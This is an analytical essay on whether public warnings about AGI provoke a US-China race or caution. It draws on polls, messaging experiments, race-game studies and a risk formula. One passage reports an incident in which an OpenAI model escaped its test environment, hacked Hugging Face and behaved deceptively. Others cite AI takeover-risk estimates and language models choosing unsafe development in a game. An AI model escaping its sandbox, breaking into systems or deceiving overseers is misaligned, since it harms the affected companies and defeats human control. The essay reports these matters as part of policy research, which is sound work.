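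Because safety mechanisms built into chips would take years to spread, an agreement in the next year or two would have to rely on people, paperwork and access to buildings. Campaigners could usefully ask for these now, because trained evaluators and a register of chips would also help a single government enforce its own rules.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that faster development could steady relations between the United States and China. If she is right, campaigners who win an agreement to slow down could do harm by prolonging the most dangerous period.

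The race models offer her some support. States have the most reason to cut corners when they are nearly level, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues both sides pause at a much lower C when one has a clear lead. A sprint that ended the uncertainty about who was ahead might therefore make the race less intense. Two countries with powerful AI might also settle into the kind of deterrence that made additional nuclear weapons less valuable.

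But this only works if the country that sprints keeps control of what it builds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing takes the leader further beyond what safety research can handle, and the danger grows or at best stays the same. The sprint might not produce a clear lead either, since the rival would probably speed up in response. The case for going faster is most plausible to someone who thinks that war between the powers is the main danger and that alignment is fairly easy.

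Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in a country's interest even if the country cares only about itself. They think racing makes catastrophe more likely, partly by destabilizing nuclear deterrence and leaving too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they see cooperation, possibly with carefully designed deterrence, as a realistic alternative.

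Their doubt about domination matters most for campaigners. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold at which a pause becomes possible, from 1.6 to 0.8. Persuading officials that second place is tolerable can do as much for an agreement as persuading them that disaster would be terrible, without advertising AI's power. But Dung also co-authored the model, so it isn't independent support for the argument.

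A government could accept most of this and still race. If it sees even a modest chance that the winner would gain permanent control, it may decide that it must not lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the chance that nobody ends up in control. Which consideration matters more depends on how hard alignment is, and on whether a leader trusts an inspector's report more than an intelligence agency's guess.

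### Can failed talks do damage?

A failed attempt to reach an agreement can do harm, because talks affect trust. This matters to anyone who thinks an agreement is unlikely but favours trying anyway because they assume failure is harmless.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China would stop if others did. Suppose also that a China willing to stop would accept the proposed terms 70% of the time, while one determined to race would sign 20% of the time for appearances. The talks then have an even chance of success. Success would raise the American estimate to 84%, and failure would lower it to 36%. If a race is certain when the estimate is below 50% and unlikely when it is above 80%, the talks are equally likely to make a race unlikely or certain. Without them, the estimate would stay at 60%, where either outcome is possible.

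These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much a refusal reveals about China's willingness. If even a willing China would accept the terms only 30% of the time, perhaps because the terms would expose its chip factories, failure lowers the estimate only to 57%. Failed talks do the most damage when the offer looks so reasonable that only an unwilling government would refuse it. An offer that is obviously hard to accept does little harm when it fails, but it is also less likely to succeed.

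The Baruch Plan fits the second description. The two powers already distrusted each other, so they probably learned little from its failure. The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a better example of damage, because a record number of tests followed its collapse. Without the halt, though, the nuclear powers might have carried out some of those tests earlier.

Weak agreements carry a different risk, which is that a government can sign one and tell worried voters it has dealt with the problem. The 1963 treaty removed the fallout that people feared but did not stop the arms race. The Paris Call and the White House accord could reassure voters about AI in the same way. Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying beforehand what a real limit would include, such as a cap on computing or a waiting period, so that people can recognize an agreement that falls short.

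Talks that don't produce a slowdown can also be useful. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials who have already compared testing methods could negotiate faster after an accident than officials who have never met. Smaller requests also limit the damage from a refusal. If Beijing declines to share a testing method, Americans learn little about whether it would ever stop. But if it publicly rejects a worldwide moratorium after months of campaigning, many Americans will conclude that it never would, and companies that want to go faster will have a new argument.

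## Who hears the message, and do they turn cautious or competitive?

A warning about AGI reaches voters, politicians, security officials and developers, and each group may respond differently. Karnofsky worried most about security officials, who he thought would grasp AI's power but miss its danger and adopt the competition frame. Polls and experiments show fairly well how the public responds. The other three groups are much smaller and have more direct control over the race, but the evidence about them comes mostly from speeches, private remarks and games.

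### What the public chooses

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called this extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). But they care more about keeping AI under human control. In the autumn AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government do this, while slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China, the Associated Press reported.

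Voters also favour caution when pollsters make them choose between caution and competition. In a poll that Fox News reported, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. Voters also want to keep that lead, since a year earlier the same firm had found majority support for maintaining it and slowing China down.

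The size of the majority depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A campaigner who asks for a temporary ban therefore has majority support only as long as nobody offers a milder rule. The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, so small differences in the results mean little.

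Worry about AI and eagerness to lead can go together. In the institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. Older people were also the keenest on American leadership in Pew's survey, where 56% of those aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important, against 26% of those under 30. These are different polls, so they can't show whether the same individuals hold both views, but they suggest that frightening people about AI won't by itself make them care less about who is ahead.

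Learning about AI may make people both more competitive and more cautious. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT put more weight on American leadership, even after controlling for sex, education and age. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Neither result shows that knowledge caused the attitude, because people who already care about technology also learn more about it.

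Attitudes also differ between regions. In the 32 countries that Ipsos surveyed, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to be excited about products that use AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous (Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026)). In Britain, 62% of people said such products made them nervous, against an average of 50%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. People can be excited about AI products and still support regulation. In the seven-country survey, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

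Few of these questions mention AGI. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people asked about AI think of today's chatbots, which don't pursue goals of their own. Once a system plainly did, opinion could change within weeks, as it did about Covid-19. The post says opinion inside governments could change in the same way. That might lead them to take control of AGI projects and run them responsibly, or it might slow American companies just enough for China to catch up, making both sides cut corners.

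So far, opinion about the speed of AI has been steady. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC's figure in the autumn was 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two pollsters worded their answer options differently, which could hide a small shift, but alarming news in the spring and summer clearly didn't transform opinion.

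### Messages that change people's minds

In 2019 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI race, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

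- a National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- the same warning of war appeared with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead did not clearly change either answer.

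The results are mildly reassuring, because the warning made people less competitive and the nationalist message didn't make them more so. But the experiment tested three articles on two questions, and one clear effect out of six could be partly luck. Every participant had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that claim.

Later work suggests that framing matters a good deal. In two randomised online experiments, Americans watched real CNN clips that presented China's rise either as good for both countries or as a contest that one of them must lose. The clips that showed a contest made people see more competition, feel more mistrust and anger, and want a tougher policy towards China. The clips weren't about AI, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a similar effect in a Gallup poll on AI weapons. At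 first 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% were in favour, but opinion shifted when people were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them.

Many Americans already believe China is ahead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, although American companies have the strongest models. Zhang and Dafoe found a weaker form of this belief in 2019, when 52% rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world and 46% rated American research that highly. People who learn that their country leads may feel less need to hurry, or they may want more strongly to keep the lead.

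In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played recorded arguments to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction moment by moment. In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, broken into the AI company Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. The second script was much more persuasive, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

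Some of the conservative men objected that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement because it would put China under the same rules. The groups were small, and the script that worked also called for stronger controls on chip exports, so it didn't test a purely cooperative message. But the finding suggests campaigners should answer the question about China before an opponent raises it.

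A much smaller pilot study, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 readers of a LessWrong channel how likely various kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were. Some of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, which may have made cooperation seem more likely to them. The study gives little idea of how a general audience would respond, because each group had only about 20 people, who had already read a lot about AI risk.

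All these studies record only what people say. When researchers in several countries tested political messages about AI, automation and jobs, the messages moved people's policy preferences in the intended direction but made them less willing to take political action. This is a problem for the path from public concern to safer AI, which depends on people acting. It also limits the harm from messages that lead voters to favour racing, since voters can't speed up AI development directly.

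### September 2026: a call to slow down

Politicians heard the case for caution unusually clearly in September 2026. A former Anthropic researcher's post claiming that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade had spread widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei asked the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views, and Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

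American leaders replied by talking about winning. On September 14 Trump wrote that the only control the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that nothing Amodei had said would stop America's progress. The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to answer for what they built but also thought staying ahead of China was important.

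Johnson's reply addressed a moratorium, the version of the policy that voters like least. Few voters would have objected to outside testing, and he would have had a harder time dismissing it by pointing to China. His claim about China is also consistent with the polls, since a voter can agree that rules would mean losing the lead and still want them. But politicians risk little by ignoring that preference while so few voters put AI among their top issues.

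American politicians had answered this way before. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI. In his farewell address that January, President Biden had both warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead. By September 2026 Altman had evidently changed his position, while the president was now making Cruz's argument.

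Beijing rejected the call as well. On the day of Trump's post, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the American discussion as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) gathered reactions from Chinese commentators for the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because Chinese models were catching up, and predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the call was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Outside the state press, a professor at the University of Hong Kong likewise told Fortune that the letter was "self-serving" and an attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead.

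In the letter, Amodei asked for a speed limit, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that he said were copying American models by training on their answers. To a reader in Beijing, this looks like an offer to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that is behind would often refuse such an offer. Amodei told CBS that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China and other hostile countries didn't slow down, and chip controls are one answer to that. But asking for them along with a speed limit, which reassured a cautious American, could persuade a Chinese official that the danger was a pretext.

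Global Times reflects a government line, so its experts are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. Twelve days after Trump and Guo dismissed the slowdown, their governments announced the dialogue on AI risks and the incident channel, neither of which limits the speed of development. Public statements made the week of the dismissals exaggerated how unwilling both sides were to talk, but were accurate about their unwillingness to slow down.

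### What security officials hear

Some evidence supports Karnofsky's fear about security officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios article reporting that senior officials in the Biden administration worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said in private that every decision aimed to keep China from beating the United States to AI.

None of the worries on that list would ruin the winner of a race. A country can win and still have misinformation and unemployment, so these worries give an official no reason to stop competing. The list therefore fits Karnofsky's advice to tell people how AI could escape its makers' control. But the list is a journalist's summary of what unnamed people said, and it may leave out concerns that officials thought too sensitive or strange to mention.

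Security officials also hear "build it first" from people who have nothing to do with AI safety, and who often both believe the message and profit from it. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, describes a network of companies, think tanks and individuals who urge the government to build AI into its weapons and avoid regulation. It cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which complained in its report that the government still worked at "human speed, not machine speed". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

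This weakens Karnofsky's worry about one more warning, at least in Washington, where officials have already heard from contractors, senators and the president that AI could decide the balance of power. The worry still applies in capitals where officials haven't heard AI described as a race.

The story that China is racing for superintelligence can also be self-fulfilling. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that people associated with the United States built and promoted almost all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this and adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. American officials would then see Chinese programmes that seemed to confirm the story.

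Researchers have tried to observe security decisions more directly by having people play through AGI scenarios. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players act as the president's senior security advisers during a crisis. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete over many years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players repeatedly fell into races that destabilised the world, but they also repeatedly made international agreements, which proved hard to keep.

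The game suggests that people who have just experienced the danger of a race look for a way out of it, which is a better response than Karnofsky feared. But its players volunteer for an exercise on AI risk, and the facilitators have lessons they hope to teach. A player who signs a treaty in the game also doesn't have to defend it to a suspicious Congress or answer for it if the other side cheats.

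### Aschenbrenner and the case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the competitive message in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after. The series argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security because it would give whoever had it an enormous military advantage, and that the United States must therefore get there first. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of the effort before the end of the decade.

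Aschenbrenner knew about the danger. In 2023 he wrote *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, and *Situational Awareness* devotes a long section to how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. He thought a comfortable lead would make this easier, because the leader could spend some of its time on safety, while a close race would leave no time for it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead does allow more precautions. But the essay may also shrink the lead, if China reads that superintelligence decides everything and starts racing too.

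He is therefore a harder case than Karnofsky's friend, who heard only half of the argument. A person can understand that AI might escape control and still conclude that their own country should build it first, for the same reason that Tan's responsible laboratory speeds up. Besides explaining the danger, the speaker would have to show such a listener that the country's own project is unsafe, or that an agreement with the rival could work.

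Aschenbrenner also asks security officials to do what their institutions already know how to do. He names an opponent and a deadline, and he calls for secrecy, chips and power stations. People who warn about lost control often ask the same officials to hold back, cooperate with an adversary and trust inspectors. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's essays caused this, and the commission was already wary of China, but it was the kind of response he was calling for.

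Critics of Aschenbrenner reply that officials can choose which parts of AI to treat as a threat. Officials could, for instance, define the security problem as the unrestricted release of dangerous models, or a reckless rush to develop them, rather than as all progress by a rival. A speaker could therefore ask security officials to protect model weights from theft, detect secret training runs and plan for an AI system that escapes. These are all ordinary security tasks, and a cautious agreement would need every one of them.

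The public seems to prefer the warning. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, and 82% thought companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The poll presented these statements without an opposing argument, which inflates agreement. But Aschenbrenner didn't need broad public support, because the kind of programme he expected depends on a president, a few committee chairs and the companies.

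### How rivals behave in a race game

Developers hear messages about danger, but they also watch their competitors, and an experiment with human players suggests that what competitors do matters more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put about 340 people recruited online into pairs, with each person playing a company.

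In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

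The rules imply the following average payoffs for someone who makes the same choice in all nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely whatever the rival does, but when it is 60% or 90%, a player does best by copying the rival. Two safe players each get 59 and neither would gain by switching, but a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival loses the prize.

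In a planned comparison, Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%. How much risk a person would accept in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. When the players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival made the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe about 1.8 times as high. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely.

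If developers behave in the same way, a campaign that raises their estimate of the risk from 60% to 90% may change little, while news that a competitor has skipped its safety tests could make them skip theirs. For the same reason, reports that a competitor is taking precautions should make them more careful. Campaigners often try to shame a company by publicising its carelessness. This may bring in a regulator, but it also gives every other company reason to think that careful companies are falling behind.

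The result about rivals is weaker evidence than a planned test, because Domingos and Han looked for it after their original predictions failed. Each choice also depends on everything before it, so the figure of 1.8 describes a pattern, not a proven cause. The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, competing for small sums. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AGI disaster would hit everyone.

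*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People made the unsafe choice 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

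An average can hide very different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while every game that Claude Opus 5 played fell into two. A researcher who used language models to predict how executives would respond to a warning would therefore miss much of the variety among real people.

The models' choices also depended on the description of the company's executive. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it made the unsafe choice 20% of the time with no description of the executive, 63% of the time with a sentence portraying the executive as very willing to take risks, and 6% of the time with one portraying the executive as cautious. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, a line in an agent's instructions about beating a competitor might change how careful it is. But Pham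 and colleagues warn that the models may not understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model they tested, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next position correctly only 22% of the time.

### Developers and their staff

Executives have said for years that they would slow down if their rivals did. Ma predicted that none of them would slow down alone, which was only partly right, since Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The delay fits the results of the game, in which players acted more safely when they were ahead. It also shows that a company does much less alone than it asks everyone to do together.

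On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's essay, which has nearly the same title, followed less than seven weeks later. The timing suggests that staff opinion made it easier for him to speak, but he had been worried about AI for a decade, and no public evidence shows that the letter changed his mind.

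The signatories work where the competition frame should be strongest. Many own shares that would be worth more if their company won, and they see every day how close their rivals are. They still asked for a common effort rather than help in beating anyone, which counts against the idea that people inside a race can only take the message as a reason to speed up. But people who sign such letters are the most concerned employees, and the letter doesn't show what their colleagues think. The signatories also asked the government to act, so a person could sign and still keep working to make models more capable.

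In late September, millions of Americans thought AI was moving too fast but had no direct way to slow it. A few hundred senior researchers could slow it, because companies can't easily replace them and each could refuse a project, insist on more testing or move to safety work without waiting for an election. They are also the people who could do the most harm if the message backfires, because a worried researcher can start another company, as Amodei did after leaving OpenAI.

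## When do the four conditions add up to net good?

Raising the salience of AGI does net good if the caution it creates reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the racing it encourages increases it. A short formula can combine timelines, race intensity, the chance of an agreement and the audience. Nobody has measured its inputs, so the numbers below are illustrations. They show which disagreements would change the answer, but not whether a particular campaign does good.

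### The formula and three cases

Take a single campaign, and let

- c be the share of the added attention that makes people cautious, while the rest makes them competitive
- T be the chance that this caution becomes a binding rule before AGI arrives
- B be the risk that such a rule removes, in percentage points
- S be the saturation of the race, from 0 (plenty of room to speed up) to 1 (no room at all)
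- H be the risk, in percentage points, that the campaign would add if everyone it reached became competitive and S were 0

change in risk = (1 − c) × (1 − S) × H − c × T × B

The part before the minus sign is the harm from racing, and the part after it is the benefit from caution. If the result is positive, the campaign makes a catastrophe more likely.

T covers only rules that the campaign helps bring about, not laws a government would have passed anyway. If a campaign half as large had half the effect on both H and T, the result would halve and keep its sign. Real effects may not shrink in proportion, because a small campaign may add almost nothing to T and still excite one investor who adds to H.

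Suppose that B = 10, H = 4 and c = 0.5, so that attention splits evenly between caution and competition.

| Case | T | S | Risk added by racing | Risk removed by caution | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet field | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | +1.1 |
| Hard race, some hope of agreement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Hard race, almost no hope | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |

In the quiet field, few rivals are trying for AGI and governments see little reason to regulate it, so the campaign mostly creates racers. In a hard race, attention adds only a quarter as much racing. That reduction is enough to make the campaign worthwhile when an agreement is possible, but not when one is almost hopeless. The saturation argument therefore can't justify a campaign by itself, because even a small harm needs some benefit to outweigh it.

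### Which inputs change the answer

Setting the change in risk to zero gives the share of attention that must turn into caution for the campaign to break even:

break-even c = (1 − S) × H / ((1 − S) × H + T × B)

In the quiet field this is 3.2/4.2, or about 0.76. In the hard race with some hope it is 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29, so the campaign does good even if most of its audience hears a call to compete. With almost no hope it is 0.8/1.0, or 0.80.

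The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to reverse the result.

| Input | Quiet field (harmful) | Some hope (helpful) | Almost no hope (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, from 0.5 | above 0.76 | below 0.29 | above 0.80 |
| T | from 0.1 to above 0.32 | from 0.2 to below 0.08 | from 0.02 to above 0.08 |
| S | from 0.2 to above 0.75 | from 0.8 to below 0.5 | from 0.8 to above 0.95 |
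| B, from 10 | above 32 | below 4 | above 40 |
| H, from 4 | below 1.25 | above 10 | below 1 |

All three results hold for any c between 0.3 and 0.7, so a campaigner doesn't need to know first whether 40% or 60% of the public will respond with caution. Choosing a different audience can matter much more. The campaign lowers the risk in all three cases if c is 0.9, perhaps because it speaks only to safety-minded engineers, and raises the risk in all three if c is 0.2.

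When the race is hard, T is the input to argue about, because the two hard races differ only in T and the result changes sign at 8%. Washington and the leading American companies in late 2026 resemble one of these two cases more than the quiet field, because private spending is already so high. A capital where officials have barely discussed AGI looks more like the quiet field. Two people who agree that Washington is in a hard race can still reach opposite conclusions if one puts T at 5% and the other at 15%, and neither the talks between Trump and Xi nor the polls can settle which of them is right.

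B could be far larger than 10. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most demanding of five plans and at 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A single rule is unlikely to cut the risk from 75% to 7%, but if one did, B would be 68, and the campaign in the quiet field would lower the risk by 1.8 points instead of raising it by 1.1.

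Where rules would remove a lot of risk, racing is also very dangerous, so H would probably be larger too. In Li Gan's model, a common rule removes 69 points of risk, a second laboratory adds 47, and a fourth adds 6. If B and H both grow sevenfold, every result grows sevenfold and none changes sign. Only the ratio of H to B affects the sign, so someone who becomes more worried about AGI in general has no new reason to favour or oppose publicity.

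### How the conditions depend on one another

The tables vary one input at a time, but a change in timelines affects several. If AGI is near, there is less time for both rules and new rivals, so T is lower and S is higher. Believing that AGI is near may also lower c, as in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled.

Here is an invented example, with B = 10 and H = 4 as before.

| AGI arrives in | c | T | S | Change in risk |
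|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.9 | +0.12 |
| 6 years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 15 years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.4 |

T is no higher at fifteen years than at six because the extra time also lets attention fade and governments discover the problem on their own. With these inputs, the campaign does good only when AGI is neither very near nor very far off. Other inputs would give a different pattern, so the example shows only that the campaign's value needn't steadily rise or fall as timelines lengthen.

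Adjusting only one input can be misleading. Suppose someone who expected AGI in six years now expects it in two, and lowers T to 0.03 without changing S or c. The formula then gives +0.45, a benefit nearly four times as large as the harm in the two-year row. If T and 1 − S shrink by the same factor, the result keeps its sign but moves closer to zero. Shorter timelines turn a good campaign into a bad one only if they reduce the chance of a rule by a larger factor than they reduce new racing.

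An experiment on jobs suggests that telling the public AGI is near creates little urgency and so does little to raise T. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how Menon and Zhang had American adults read about the rapid development of generative AI. The readers predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed, even when they read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. Unemployment is a milder threat than catastrophe, so a warning about losing control of AI might have moved them more.

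A more intense race can also lower T, because companies with more at stake lobby harder against limits and states that are racing hard trust each other less. Someone who raises S because the race has become more intense should also check whether T has fallen. In the hard race with some hope, T can drop from 0.2 to 0.08 before the campaign stops doing good.

Dependence can also work in a campaign's favour. Suppose leaders are equally likely to take the danger seriously, in which case c = 0.7 and T = 0.3, or not, in which case c = 0.3 and T = 0.1. Caution removes 2.1 points of risk in the first case and 0.3 in the second, an average of 1.2. This is more than the 1.0 point implied by the average values, c = 0.5 and T = 0.2, because caution is more common when it can achieve more.

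Even B can depend on timing. Tan argues that monitoring calms a race as long as it confirms that no rival can deploy AGI soon, but that near the end of the race it could prompt a lagging country to rush out an unsafe system. A rule that only requires openness could therefore reduce risk a lot if it comes early but much less if it comes late, unless the rivals have also agreed to share the benefits of AGI.

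### Messages, shocks and fading attention

In the formula, a campaign's content matters only through c, but in practice it also affects which rule people ask for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for engaging the public in AI's risks and for moving from warnings of catastrophe to concrete harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships. Suppose a message about such harms made 80% of its audience cautious and raised T to 0.3, but the resulting rule mostly protected workers and children and removed only 1 point of catastrophic risk. In the hard race with some hope, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.08 points. The warning about catastrophe, which persuades fewer people and leads to a rule less often, lowers it by 0.6 points. Concrete messages do better only if the rules they produce also limit dangerous development.

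The content of a message can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. A speaker who begins with the diseases AGI could cure, to seem balanced, may therefore weaken support for the rule they want. The experiment concerned the environment, though, and messages about AGI safety may not have the same effect.

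Sudden events can change every input at once. If the hard race with almost no hope also has a 20% chance of an accident serious enough to raise T from 0.02 to 0.4, the average T becomes 0.096, just above the break-even point. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.08 points, almost entirely because it persuaded people before the accident. But if the accident also frightens governments into crash programmes, so that S falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the campaign raises the risk by 0.08 points instead.

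*Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* describes a government takeover of AGI projects, which such a shock could bring about, as the least bad outcome. But the saviour premium that Tan describes is a reason to think the shock could do harm, because if disaster looks worse, a team that trusts its own safeguards is more eager to deploy first. With the same chances of a safe AI as before (50% for the team and 40% for its rival) and a deployment cost of 1, the team would rush even without a prize once it put the damage from a disaster at 10.

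Attention usually fades after a shock or a campaign, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972. He described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises what solving it would require, and loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tests for this pattern using 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during or just after the peak of public concern.

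But activity did not return to its old level. In the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Some of this was the government reorganising what it had already built, but the government also started more new organisations than it had before the peak. So a burst of concern can keep affecting policy after the public has moved on, as long as it leaves an agency behind. T should include rules that such an agency writes years later.

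But the evidence covers only five areas, and a new organisation doesn't necessarily do anything useful. The finding also applies to both sides of the formula, because a burst of competitive attention can leave behind an office for winning the race, with staff who have reasons to keep it going.

### When one optimist can decide for everyone

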